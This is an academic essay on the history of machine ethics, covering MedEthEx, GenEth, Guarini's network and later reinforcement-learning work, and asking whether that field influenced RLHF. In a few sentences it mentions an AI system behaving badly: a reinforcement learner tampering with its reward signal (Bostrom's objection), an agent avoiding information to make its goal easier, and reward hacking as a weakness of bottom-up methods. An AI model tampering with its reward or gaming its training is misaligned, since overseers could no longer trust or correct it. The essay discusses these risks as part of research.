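Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, began with the shortcomings of their earlier program, Jeremy, which multiplied each person's expected pleasure or displeasure by its likelihood and recommended the action with the highest total. Such a program can recommend killing one person to save five, which most ethicists think is wrong. The researchers preferred the philosopher W. D. Ross's theory that people have several duties, such as keeping promises and avoiding harm, and that any of them can give way to a stronger one. But Ross relied on intuition to decide which duty is stronger in a given case. Anderson and colleagues wanted a program to learn this from cases on which ethicists agree.

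Their program, MedEthEx, handles a single dilemma. A patient has refused a treatment, and the doctor can either accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind. An ethicist scores both actions on the duties to avoid harm, do good and respect the patient's autonomy, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction. Trying again always scores −1 on autonomy. Accepting the refusal scores +2 on autonomy if the patient decided freely and with a proper understanding, and +1 if the doctor has doubts about that.

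In one of the four cases the program learned from, a man refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, because his religion has always forbidden him to take medicine. The doctor can try again to persuade him or accept his refusal. Trying again scores 2 for avoiding harm, 2 for doing good and −1 for autonomy, while accepting scores −2, −2 and 2 on the same duties. Ethicists think the doctor should accept, so the program subtracts the scores for trying again from those for accepting and gets −4, −4 and 3.

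| What the patient refuses, and why | Right action | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A life-saving antibiotic, for religious reasons | Accept | −4 | −4 | 3 |
| 2. A drug that eases the symptoms of a passing virus, because of false rumours | Accept | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| 3. Chemotherapy that would add a few months of life, because he has convinced himself that he has no cancer | Try again | 2 | 2 | −2 |
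| 4. Safe surgery to remove a large growth on his face, probably because of depression | Try again | 0 | 4 | −2 |

Each case also supplies a counterexample. If accepting is better than trying again, then trying again is not better than accepting, so the program reverses the signs and stores the result as a case that its rule must exclude. It then uses inductive logic programming, a technique that searches for if-then rules covering all the examples and none of the counterexamples. MedEthEx learned that one action is preferable to another if at least one of these conditions holds:

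- its autonomy score is higher by 3 or more
- its harm score is lower by no more than 1, its good score by no more than 3 and its autonomy score by no more than 1
- its harm score is higher by 1 or more, and its autonomy score is lower by no more than 2
- its good score is higher by 3 or more, and its autonomy score is lower by no more than 2

Here a higher harm score means the action does more to avoid harm. Under this rule, the doctor should challenge a refusal if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow some harm or deprive the patient of a large benefit.

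The rule also covers new cases. Suppose a misinformed patient refuses a treatment that would prevent some harm but bring no other benefit. Trying again is better than accepting the refusal by 2 on harm and worse by 2 on autonomy, so the third condition holds and the doctor should try again. Anderson and colleagues found that the rule gave the right answer in all 14 cases outside the training set.

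The result is less impressive than it sounds, because the dilemma allows only 18 cases and the ethicist who helped settle the right answers belonged to the team. People also do much of the moral judging before the program starts. For example, a doctor and the man with the facial growth would probably disagree about whether he was refusing freely, but the answer is entered as an input to the program.

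### Why the Andersons rejected weights

Akrour and colleagues would later score a robot's behaviour as a weighted sum of features. Anderson and colleagues had considered weighting the duties in this way and concluded that it could not express how they relate. Their four training cases are enough to show why. Let h, g and a be the weights for avoiding harm, doing good and respecting autonomy. The right action gets the higher score only if

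- case 1: 3a > 4(h + g)
- case 2: a > g
- case 3: h + g > a
- case 4: 2g > a

Cases 2 and 4 mean that 2g is larger than g, so g is positive. Since a is larger than g, a is also positive. By case 3, 4(h + g) is larger than 4a. Case 1 would then make 3a larger than 4a, which is impossible for a positive number, so no set of weights fits all four judgments.

This rules out fixed weights, but not scores. Suppose each point for avoiding harm is worth 2 and each point for doing good is worth 1. Accepting a fully autonomous refusal is worth 13, accepting a doubtful one is worth 3, and trying again earns nothing for autonomy. For the religious patient, accepting then scores −4 − 2 + 13 = 7 and trying again scores 4 + 2 = 6. These numbers give the right answer in all 18 cases. A deep network like the one Christiano and colleagues used can learn an uneven score like this, so a reward model could in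 principle have learned the ethicists' judgments from comparisons.

The Andersons also wanted the program to explain its decisions, and MedEthEx's conditions do this better than a score. Scores of 7 and 6 show a doctor which action rated higher, but not why. With MedEthEx, the doctor can read the conditions, see which one applied and trace it back to the case that produced it.

### GenEth and the car that takes over

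*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) extended the approach to any dilemma an ethicist describes. MedEthEx started with a fixed list of duties, whereas GenEth builds its list through dialogue with the ethicist. One example dilemma is whether a car should take control from its driver.

In the first case, the driver changes lanes to avoid an object, and the new lane is clear. The ethicist scores both options on preventing a collision, staying in lane and respecting the driver's autonomy, and judges that the car should leave the driver in control. That option scores the same as taking control on the first two and 2 points higher on autonomy. GenEth starts with a rule that counts every action as preferable to every other, and tightens it until it no longer prefers taking control in this case. The rule now requires only that the preferred action's autonomy score be no more than 1 point below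 the other's.

In the second case, the driver keeps drifting out of the lane with nothing ahead. The car should take over, and the differences are 0, 2 and −2. The old rule gives the wrong answer, so GenEth tightens it and adds an alternative. An action is now preferable if it scores higher on lane-keeping, or if it scores no more than 1 lower on both lane-keeping and autonomy.

If the ethicist gives opposite answers to two cases with identical scores, GenEth reports a contradiction. The Andersons treated a conflict between two considered judgments as a reason to look for something morally relevant that the scores had missed. The ethicist must therefore find either a feature that distinguishes the cases or a difference in degree. Christiano and colleagues instead handled such conflicts statistically, by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time.

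After six driving cases, GenEth had a rule with five conditions, any one of which was enough to make one action preferable to another. One condition was doing better at staying in lane, and another was doing better at preventing a collision. If one option keeps the car in its lane but hits an object, and the other leaves the lane to avoid it, the rule makes each option preferable to the other. None of the six cases had set lane-keeping against avoiding a collision, and Anderson and Anderson acknowledged that further cases would probably refine the rule. A reward model can also be wrong about a situation missing from its training data, but it cannot rank each of two options above the other, because it gives each option a single score.

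Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth's rules against the judgments of five ethicists, who answered 28 questions about four kinds of dilemma, including the driving one and the patient who refuses treatment. The ethicists agreed with the program on 123 of 140 answers, or 88%, and a majority agreed with it on every question. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time. The other four agreed on 95 of 112 answers, or 85%. About 60% of the questions repeated cases from training. The Andersons called the test an Ethical Turing Test and credited the idea to Allen, Varner and Zinser's 2000 paper.

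### Guarini's network

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy holds that people can tell right from wrong without relying on moral principles, and has suggested that neural networks might show how they could learn to do so. Marcello Guarini, a philosopher at the University of Windsor in Canada, tried out this suggestion in *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases* (2006), which described a network that learned from examples without being given any moral rules.

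Wallach (2007), in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)*, summarises Guarini's experiment. Guarini trained a network on 22 short cases about two people called Jack and Jill. For example, it is permissible for Jack to kill Jill if innocent lives are saved, but not if he makes a lot of money. The network then classified 38 further cases fairly well, but its results were sensitive to the choice of training cases. It could become biased against men or women unless Jack and Jill appeared in matching examples. It also could not give reasons for its answers, which Guarini thought a more fully developed moral agent would need to do.

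In a later version of the network, Guarini entered each case one phrase at a time, first "Jill", then "kills", then the motive and the consequence. The network's 24 hidden units kept track of the earlier phrases, and it learned to output 1 for permissible actions and −1 for impermissible ones. Guarini trained it to classify the unfinished case after each phrase, because training only on complete cases was slower and sometimes failed. This version used 59 training cases and 267 test cases.

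Guarini's neural network turned a described action into a number between −1 and 1, which makes it close to a reward model in form. It learned from verdicts on single cases rather than from comparisons, as TAMER did from key presses. Guarini wanted to use the network to examine whether moral reasoning depends on principles, not to train a robot. Much of his later paper is about how the network comes to represent similar cases with similar internal states.

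### Compared with a reward model

MedEthEx is the closest parallel with RLHF. Anderson and colleagues asked people to choose the better of two actions, and a program generalised from their choices. Ethicists still scored each duty, but they never had to say how many points of autonomy were worth one point of harm. Similarly, the people who taught a simulated robot to do backflips in 2017 never had to give a backflip a numerical score.

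| | MedEthEx and GenEth | The 2017 reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges | Ethicists, on cases where they agree | Mostly contractors following the researchers' instructions |
| What they compare | Two actions, scored on a few duties | Two video clips |
| Amount of training | 4 cases for the patient dilemma, 6 for driving | Hundreds or thousands of comparisons per task |
| Conflicting answers | A sign of a missing feature or degree | Treated as error |
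| What the program learns | A readable rule | A network that gives each step a number |
| Use in training a policy | None | Supplies the reward |

Reinforcement learning adds up rewards over time, but the Andersons' rules don't provide rewards. They can still guide behaviour. Anderson and Anderson suggested that a machine could use a rule to sort its available actions and then take the best one. Such a machine would resemble TAMER, which also chooses the most approved action at each moment. Unlike in TAMER, the rule would stay the same while the machine acted.

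The rules could also have supplied comparisons for preference-based reinforcement learning. In the cancer experiment by Cheng and colleagues, a handwritten rule ranked the treatments, and a rule learned from medical ethicists could have replaced it. But this would have combined two methods that were already complete, and neither group seems to have noticed the possibility.

The reference lists support the same conclusion. None of the 11 references in the MedEthEx article or the 18 in the GenEth paper is about inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) or preference learning. This is weak evidence in the case of MedEthEx, because preference-based reinforcement learning did not exist in 2006 and IRL was only a few years old. It is stronger evidence in the case of GenEth, because Anderson and Anderson compared their technique with several others, including the support vector machine, on which Akrour's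 ranking method was based. They rejected the support vector machine because people can hardly interpret what it learns and because there are few agreed examples in ethics to learn from.

They presented GenEth at the 2014 AAAI conference, whose proceedings also include a paper by Loftin, MacGlashan, Littman and others on learning from praise and punishment. Both groups taught machines through human judgments, and two members of the second group soon took an interest in machine ethics.

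### Abel, MacGlashan and Littman

MacGlashan and Littman had been working for some time on ways for machines to learn from people when they wrote about ethics with David Abel, a colleague at Brown University. In *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016) argued that reinforcement learning was general enough to describe an ideal ethical agent. They presented the paper on 13 February 2016 at an AAAI workshop in Phoenix, whose proceedings Stuart Russell co-edited.

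Abel and colleagues knew the machine ethics literature and mostly criticised it. Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues had built systems that reason about obligations in formal logic, but a programmer has to write all the ethical rules in advance. MedEthEx can learn, but only about duties that someone has already listed. Neither MedEthEx nor Guarini's network is part of a general system for learning and acting, and the network's decisions are also hard to explain. Abel and colleagues did not always read this work closely. They refer to Guarini as "Marcello", his first name, and describe MedEthEx as learning an order of preference among duties. Its training cases rule out any fixed order, because autonomy prevails in two of them and is overridden in the other two.

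They modelled their own agent's decisions as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that cannot see everything that matters. They treated the correct ethical standard, a function that assigns values to outcomes, as one of the facts hidden from the agent. The agent starts with beliefs about what the standard might be, updates them as it gets evidence, and chooses the actions with the highest expected value.

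Their first test was a deliberately absurd problem from Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher. An agent thinks there is a 50% chance that baking cakes is ethical and a 50% chance that killing people is ethical instead. Baking a cake is worth 1 if baking is ethical, and killing three people is worth 3 if killing is ethical. The wrong choice is worth nothing. Without asking which is ethical, the agent can expect 0.5 from baking or 1.5 from killing. If it asks first and then does what is right, it can expect 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so it asks.

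Armstrong had worried that an agent whose goal changes as it learns might avoid information, or seek it out, to make the goal easier to achieve. Abel and colleagues prevented this by keeping the goal fixed and letting only the agent's beliefs about it change. The agent then has nothing to gain from avoiding information, because the goal is the same whether or not the agent knows it.

In the second test, a person sends a robot into a burning room to fetch an object. The robot does not know whether the person cares more about the object or the robot. It can go through the fire, take a longer and safer route, or ask the person which matters more, which carries a small penalty of 0.5. Abel and colleagues concluded that the robot should ask whenever there is a fire. By the values they give, however, it should ask only if it already thinks there is more than about a 62.5% chance that the person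 cares more about the object. Otherwise it should take the safe route without asking.

In these examples, asking a question reveals the correct standard with certainty. Real agents would need another way to learn it, and Abel and colleagues turned to preference learning for this. They proposed using IRL, including Ziebart's version, to learn from demonstrations, and Loftin's algorithm to learn from praise and punishment. They also asked who should teach such an agent and how to settle conflicts between teachers. The agent could learn from a single owner who takes responsibility, or it could combine everyone's preferences. The papers on TAMER and preference-based policy learning had not raised these as ethical questions.

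The dates suggest that the methods came before the ethics work. Littman had co-written a paper on IRL in 2011, and he and MacGlashan had worked on human feedback by 2014. They published the ethics paper in 2016 and the paper on COACH in 2017, so an idea from the ethics paper could have reached COACH, which Christiano and colleagues cited. But the ethics paper treats feedback as evidence about a hidden moral standard, while COACH treats it as a measure of how far an action improves on the agent's usual behaviour. Christiano and colleagues mentioned COACH only as a method unsuited to their purpose.

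In the ethics paper's other arguments, Abel and colleagues engage more with AI safety writing than with machine ethics. Bostrom had objected that a clever enough reinforcement learner would tamper with its reward signal. They replied that this applies only to agents that try to maximize the reward they receive. An agent that knows its reward function judges its plans by that function, so it would see no gain in changing the signal. This reply does not help when people can't write the function down, which is why they needed the hidden standard.

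### How machine ethics adopted reinforcement learning

Other researchers soon applied reinforcement learning to ethics. *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) combined an agent's policy with one based on human behaviour, so that designers could concentrate on the task while the agent learned everyday ethics from the human data. The method assumes that most human behaviour is ethical, whatever people are trying to achieve. That may be reasonable for driving or shopping, but the agent would also learn any bad habits that most people share.

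This work also drew on philosophers' theories. *The Virtuous Machine* (2018) likened machine learning to Aristotle's account of how people become virtuous through practice. It also addresses where the rewards come from, which Wallach's early writing had left open. If a designer chooses them according to a moral theory, the system is partly top-down, even though the agent learns from experience.

In 2021, the reinforcement learning paper *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* cited Abel and colleagues' paper as an example of machine ethics and added that ideas from the field could inspire reward functions. If machine ethics contributed to preference learning, ideas must have moved in this direction, but the paper presents this as a possibility, four years after Christiano and colleagues published their method.

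The methods used to build medical ethics advisers have changed considerably since MedEthEx. The Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (IEAI) in Munich has finished a project to build an adviser for doctors facing ethical dilemmas. According to IEAI's *METHAD*, the researchers tested reinforcement learning, IRL and a form of IRL for behaviour that reflects several intentions. Littman's 2011 paper had dealt with this last form.

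Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) applied on a larger scale the approach that Guarini had tried with 22 cases. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, they trained a neural network called Delphi on people's judgments of everyday actions. It can tell that helping a friend is generally good but helping a friend spread fake news is not. The team included the philosopher Regina Rini and Oren Etzioni, who had co-written the 1994 call to formalise Asimov's First Law. Delphi did not need reinforcement learning, but Liwei Jiang and two teammates worked on a 2022 paper about teaching agents in interactive stories to follow social norms.

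### The 2024 review

Vishwanath and colleagues surveyed this work by searching seven databases for papers that mentioned reinforcement learning together with machine ethics, value alignment or a related term. They found 605 results, and they give their final sample as 62 papers in one place and 48 in another. The number of papers per year rose steadily from 2020 and peaked in 2023, the last full year they covered.

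They write that most researchers used IRL or multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which an agent pursues several goals at once, such as finishing a job and behaving well. But their table lists 13 papers under multi-objective methods, 7 under IRL, and 14 under ordinary reinforcement learning. IRL was therefore popular, but it was not the main choice. Changing the reward function was the most common way to make an agent behave ethically.

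In one example, an agent in a game finds rubbish in its path on the way to a goal and has to put it in a bin instead of throwing it at other agents. In another, a vegan version of Pac-Man, eating the ghosts is unethical, and one group had an agent learn this from human demonstrations. Vishwanath and colleagues found it hard to see some of the other examples as involving ethics at all. One was a robot chef that learns to cook what its owner likes. It comes from a paper co-written by Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, two of the inventors of cooperative IRL.

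Peter Stone, who developed TAMER with Knox, also appears in the sample. In 2019 he and two colleagues described a way to teach social behaviour through human reinforcement, using an agent that learns to play Tetris while respecting people's preferences about where the colours go. The review counts this paper as machine ethics, although the first TAMER paper, published eleven years earlier, cited nothing from the field. The reviewers included the 2019 paper because "value alignment" was one of their search terms, so its inclusion is little evidence of what Stone had read in 2008.

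The search also missed relevant work. Vishwanath and colleagues do not cite Abel, MacGlashan and Littman, although few papers fit their subject better. They acknowledge that a review of such a scattered field is unlikely to be complete. Most of the papers they found do not specify who decides what counts as ethical, and the reviewers urge researchers to state their assumptions about this.

### Machine ethics in 2025 and 2026

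Some recent work tries to keep the advantages the Andersons saw in rules while still using reinforcement learning. In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, a master's thesis at Saarland University, Dargasz (2025) describes an agent that has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. The agent might bump people into the river, and others may have already fallen in and will drown unless it rescues them.

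The agent's rules link facts to obligations. If someone is in the water, it ought to rescue them, and if someone is on the bridge, it ought not to push them off. When it cannot meet both obligations, a priority order determines which comes first. The agent learns to make deliveries and rescue people through reinforcement learning, and a separate safety component can block actions that would break a prohibition.

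The agent learns the rules from a "moral judge", which in the experiments was a program, like the expert in Akrour's maze. Suppose the agent ignores a drowning person because it has no rule about rescue. The judge tells it that the person in the water was a reason to act, and the agent adds the missing rule. In RLHF, a person comparing two clips would indicate only that the one with the rescue was better, and the reward model would have to infer why from many such comparisons. In Dargasz's system the judge supplies the reason directly, but someone must first decide which facts the agent can recognise as morally relevant.

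Because the rules are explicit, people can also disagree with them. Dargasz considers an agent that prioritizes rescue and pushes someone off the bridge to reach a drowning person, and thinks the agent's reasoning is arguably sound. Many ethicists would object, and the Andersons had rejected their first program's theory partly because it could approve of sacrificing one person for others. With a learned reward, people might discover the same priority only when the agent acted on it.

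In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) worry that machine ethics has neglected philosophy as it has adopted reinforcement learning. Marija Slavkovik also co-wrote the 2024 review. The two say that logic-based methods used to dominate the field, and that researchers now tend to treat morality as one more goal to express in a reward function. They say the standard approach is to let people train an agent or give it feedback without asking whether that training or feedback is suitable. They note that other researchers see RLHF as increasingly dominant in machine ethics.

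They raise two objections to relying on RLHF: an agent's moral behaviour may not carry over to new surroundings, and the agent can justify a decision only by saying that it maximised the reward. The second objection resembles Guarini's complaint about his own network and the Andersons' reason for choosing logic. It is somewhat too strong for language models, which can produce detailed justifications, though a plausible justification need not describe how the model reached its decision.

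Their remedy comes from metanormative theory, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral and other standards have in common. One of its distinctions is that good and bad come in degrees, while right and wrong do not. Rewards also come in degrees, so they can show that one action is better than another without showing that either is right. MedEthEx has the same limitation, since its rule only picks the preferable of two actions. Guarini's network, by contrast, was trained to judge whether an action is permissible at all.

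## What the cases share, where they differ, and how they have been read

The founders of the four technical lineages behind RLHF cited no work on machine ethics. This is stronger evidence that machine ethics did not influence the later lineages than that it did not influence the first, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL).

| Lineage | Dates | Problem to be solved | Source of the mathematics | Machine ethics works cited | People in common | Was machine ethics there to be cited? |
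|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse reinforcement learning | 1998–2008 | Working out what an animal or an expert is trying to achieve | Dynamic and linear programming, support vector machines, statistical physics | None | None known at the time; Russell and Wallach attended some of the same meetings from 2015 | Barely in 1998–2000, yes by 2008 |
| TAMER | 2008–2014 | Letting people who can't program teach an agent quickly | Supervised learning, with delays based on reaction-time experiments | None | None known; Knox probably studied where Allen and Varner taught | Yes, except *Moral Machines* in 2008 |
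| Preference-based policy learning | 2011–2014 | Training robots when nobody can write a reward or demonstrate the task | Learning to rank, Bayesian statistics, recommendation systems | None, but one article on swarm robots has a later machine ethicist as co-author | Winfield, through the Symbrion project | Yes |
| Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences | 2017 | Making human judgments affordable for deep reinforcement learning | The Bradley–Terry model | None | None among the authors or draft readers | Yes |

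In every case, researchers had a task whose reward function was hard to write down. They asked people for a demonstration in the first case, a verdict on each move in the second, and a choice between two attempts in the last two. Only Christiano and colleagues also gave the safety of advanced AI as a reason for their work.

### Common sources and the word "value"

The lineages drew much more on psychology, economics and control theory than on machine ethics. Russell came to IRL by considering the behaviour of horses and bees, Knox and Stone used the methods of animal trainers, and Christiano and colleagues credited their probability formula partly to psychologists who studied choice. Economists had solved a version of the IRL problem before Russell posed it. The researchers also read one another's work. Akrour and colleagues compared their method with IRL, and Christiano and colleagues discussed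 all three earlier lineages.

The idea of rewarding a machine for good behaviour was available to engineers four decades before Wallach applied it to moral machines. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces the technical history of the word "reward" to Skinner's experiments and to Edward Thorndike's law of effect, which holds that animals repeat behaviour that has satisfying results. Control engineers were writing about "reinforcement learning" by the 1960s. The paper also cites a 1960 report on adaptive circuits by Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff, who corrected each weight in proportion to the error. TAMER's rule for learning from key presses has the same form.

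"Value" is a more confusing word. Lambert, in *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of an online book on RLHF, points out that in reinforcement learning a value is a numerical estimate of future reward, while in discussions of alignment it is a moral or ethical principle. Papers on RLHF use both meanings without always distinguishing them. The numerical meaning was there from the start, since Ng and Russell defined their condition for an optimal policy in terms of the values of states. In 2011, Akrour and colleagues used "system of values" to mean a list of weights.

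The moral meaning came late. Russell connected IRL with human values only around 2014, and Christiano and colleagues mentioned "complex human values" in 2017. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025), a review of 172 papers, similarly found that researchers began publishing on value alignment in earnest around 2015. By then, three of the four lineages already had their basic methods.

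### How much a missing citation proves

A paper's reference list can show which earlier work influenced it. The 2017 paper cites the robotics research of Akrour and colleagues, who had used the same basic approach, and the writing on AI risk that supplied part of its motive. One of the cited authors, Bostrom, is a philosopher, so Christiano and colleagues were evidently willing to cite philosophy in a machine learning paper.

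But these are only the influences that researchers knew about and chose to acknowledge. Christiano and colleagues did not cite Ziebart, whose formula has the same form as theirs. Lambert and colleagues found little mention of IRL in the literature on RLHF, although fitting a reward model is a closely related problem. They think this is because researchers arrived at a stable method through engineering. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) includes a citation analysis of recent work. Reward models resemble the metrics that other researchers use to evaluate AI systems, since both score a system's output, yet papers on reward models mostly cite one another and other work from machine learning venues. Researchers can evidently miss or ignore work much closer to their own than machine ethics is.

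A missing citation is therefore stronger evidence against influence when authors would have been likely to cite a field that influenced them. Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that machine ethics influenced a paper, and assumes that authors never cite the field unless it influenced them. If influenced authors would cite it 90% of the time, a reference list without machine ethics lowers the chance of influence to about 9%. If they would cite it half the time, the chance falls to 33%, and if they would cite it only 10% of the time, it falls to 47%.

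The real rate must vary from paper to paper. It was probably lower for Russell's three-page abstract than for the 2017 paper, which has a passage on human values.

Habits in the field also affect the rate. Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018), in *On Quantifying and Understanding the Role of Ethics in AI Research*, searched the titles of 110,108 papers from leading AI, robotics and computing conferences and journals for 28 words such as "moral", "ethics", "privacy" and "security". At the AI and robotics conferences, they never found more than about 12 matches per thousand papers in any five-year period. For NIPS, where Christiano and colleagues presented their work, they could also search abstracts, and matches there peaked at about 4 per thousand. Most of the computing journals had higher rates, with up to 80 matches per thousand titles.

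Prates and colleagues counted words rather than citations, but researchers who hardly ever mention morality in a title or abstract probably don't often cite moral philosophers either. A NIPS paper would therefore probably not cite machine ethics even if its authors had learned something from the field. The same habits affected authors in all four lineages, so their four omissions are not four independent pieces of evidence. The authors' stated aims and the known origins of their equations are more informative.

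### RLHF as a bottom-up method

Tennant and colleagues place IRL and RLHF at the bottom-up end of their continuum because a machine trained in these ways learns from people's behaviour or judgments without being given a moral principle. They have a good case, since developers have used RLHF to make language models less toxic without defining toxicity for every possible sentence. Machine ethicists had favoured bottom-up learning for much the same reason.

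Classifying RLHF as bottom-up is accurate, and it also helps people know which weaknesses to look for. Tennant and colleagues list several that bottom-up methods tend to share, including a need for a great deal of experience, reward hacking and the risk that an adversary will tamper with the training data. The continuum also separates RLHF from Constitutional AI, in which language models judge another model's answers by written principles. Tennant and colleagues count Constitutional AI as a hybrid of learning and explicit rules.

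In practice, RLHF is less bottom-up than the classification suggests. The contractors who judged robots and Atari games in 2017 followed written instructions about what counted as good. Lambert and colleagues report that developers of language models generally give their workers detailed guidance too, including which values to prioritise. Developers who do this state their principles to the people giving feedback, whereas a top-down designer in Wallach's sense would program them into the machine.

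Even a perfect fit would not show where RLHF came from, and Tennant and colleagues do not claim that it would. The clearest example is IRL, which they class as fully bottom-up, although Russell posed the problem seven years before Allen, Smit and Wallach set out their two approaches. A method can therefore belong to the category without deriving from the work that named it. The category is also broad enough to include almost any procedure by which a machine learns good behaviour from experience.

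### From Bentham to the reward model

Lambert and colleagues offer a history in which machine ethics plays no part. They begin with Aristotle's *Topics*, where they find the assumption that people have preferences. The *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662 added that a person deciding what to do should consider how probable a good or evil is, as well as how great. Jeremy Bentham argued that pleasures and pains could be weighed against each other. Frank Ramsey's "Truth and Probability" (1931) was the first work to treat such ideas quantitatively.

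John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern took the next step in the 1940s with a theorem about choices between gambles, such as £40 for certain or an even chance of £100. If a person's choices meet a few consistency conditions, one can assign a number to each outcome so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected number. In theory, this gives a designer grounds for turning preferences into a score. Bellman then developed methods in control theory for maximising a total over time, and reinforcement learning researchers adapted them for agents that learn by trial and error.

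This history explains features of RLHF that machine ethics does not. A reward model reduces everything people care about to a single number, and training increases that number. Utility theory and control theory both work this way. Machine ethicists had often resisted this approach, as the Andersons did when they rejected fixed weights for duties.

Lambert and colleagues also use the history to criticise RLHF, since each step brought an assumption that may not hold for human preferences. People may not meet the consistency conditions, because their preferences change over time and depend on how the options are presented, and an annotator who compares hundreds of answers in a row may not apply the same standard throughout. Combining several people's preferences is also a problem, because Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no method of merging individual rankings of three or more options can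 satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. Developers of RLHF nevertheless fit one reward model to the judgments of many workers.

Moral philosophy does have a place in this account, through Bentham. Allen and his co-authors began by asking whether a machine could compute Bentham's theory, so machine ethics and RLHF may both draw on his work. But Allen asked what a machine ought to do, while the researchers behind RLHF used utility as economists had redefined it, as a way of describing what people choose.

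Lambert and colleagues' account is limited as evidence of influence. They say that they are not writing a survey, and their timeline combines continuous technical developments with looser conceptual links. Researchers can fit a reward model without having read Bentham, so a conceptual link does not establish influence. The references include no work by Wallach, Allen or the Andersons, but they also include no paper on TAMER, which Christiano and colleagues discussed at some length. Lambert and colleagues could therefore have left out machine ethics even if it had mattered.

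### One field under two names

Other researchers see value alignment as a continuation of machine ethics. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, come close to saying so. They say a growing number of researchers study how AI can acquire moral intelligence, list Wallach and Allen first among their examples, and call all such research value alignment. They credit Wallach and colleagues with first suggesting a hybrid approach to value alignment, and they class IRL as a bottom-up approach to it.

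Kim and colleagues have a philosophical reason for treating the work as one field. "Values" can mean whatever people happen to want, or ethical principles that someone could defend. A machine that observes people can learn only the first, because what people do doesn't show what they ought to do. Their example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and soon repeated racist remarks. They conclude that preference learning also needs independently justified principles. On this view, IRL and the logic-based work of machine ethicists are two halves of one project.

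Two other papers support this. Knoks and Slavkovik call machine ethics and value alignment overlapping disciplines, and say it is not yet clear whether the two fundamentally disagree. They observe that alignment researchers do not say they are building artificial moral agents, but that a machine aligned with human values would count as one by the standards of machine ethics. McKinlay and colleagues describe *Moral Machines* as one of the earliest reviews of how to embed human values in AI, and found that papers on value alignment frequently cite its ideas. The two literatures therefore appear to share a question, a set of categories and a founding book.

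This is good evidence that machine ethics influenced the literature on value alignment, but weaker evidence about RLHF. McKinlay and colleagues searched a database for computer science papers published up to November 2023, then ran an extra search on topics such as virtue ethics and the social contract. They also excluded unpublished drafts, where much research on language models first appears. Their sample therefore probably contains more philosophy than the papers RLHF's developers read.

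They also found that authors define value alignment in different ways. Some define it as coordinating the objectives of people and machines. McKinlay and colleagues think this definition probably comes from cooperative IRL, whose inventors cited Wiener and economists. Because the label covers work with at least two origins, calling RLHF a form of value alignment does not establish which origin it has.

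In *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?*, a position paper for a 2025 symposium in Norway, Vishwanath and Slavkovik reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They describe machine ethics and alignment as "disparate research fields" that intersect in places. They trace alignment to Wiener's warning about machines with the wrong purpose, which came decades before machine ethics. Machine ethicists mostly start from moral theories and want an agent that can recognise what is morally important. Alignment researchers avoid such theories because people disagree about them, and look for procedures that draw on human consensus. Vishwanath and Slavkovik give RLHF as an example.

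Leike, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, has described the method in terms that support this reading. In a 2018 passage that Lambert and colleagues quote, he and his co-authors wrote that reward modelling was "agnostic to the ethical paradigm", provided that people supplied enough feedback. Few machine ethicists would say this of their own systems, because much of their aim was to choose an ethical theory or to find out which one a machine had learned.

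Slavkovik described the fields as disparate in one co-written paper and as overlapping in another. The descriptions are compatible, since two fields with separate origins can come to work on the same problems. Kim and colleagues disagree with Vishwanath and Slavkovik mainly about how to classify current research. Neither group names a person, a paper or a meeting through which machine ethics reached the inventors of RLHF.

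### Who writes with whom, and who cites whom

If value alignment were simply machine ethics under a new name, the same people and references would probably appear in both. No large study has compared the two literatures, but several have compared AI safety with AI ethics, which is a much bigger field than machine ethics and is concerned with fairness, accountability and the social effects of AI.

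For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), Roytburg and Miller collected 6,442 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords to label each paper as safety, ethics or mixed, labelled the authors accordingly and mapped who had written with whom. They report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field.

This figure makes the divide look starker than it is. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety researchers, and 68.2% of ethics researchers' collaborations were with other ethics researchers. These percentages imply about 77 collaborations within ethics and 36 between the fields for every 100 within safety. Collaborations within a field would then be 177 out of 213, or 83.1%, so the total apparently counts only people who worked purely in one field.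 But 51% of the authors in the network had a mixed record.

Roytburg and Miller also measured how often chains of co-authors connect a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. Within five steps, they could connect 16.9% of such pairs, compared with 21.5% when they assigned the labels at random. They emphasise that the top 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest routes between the fields. With random labels the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this concentration comes from how co-authorship works in general.

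Citations show a wider gap. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) used a language model to classify 3,536 papers, about half from each field. It classified 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers as never referring to the other field, and only 59 papers as bringing the concerns of both together in any depth. These classifications involved a good deal of judgment, since the researchers' own ratings at first agreed only moderately with the model's.

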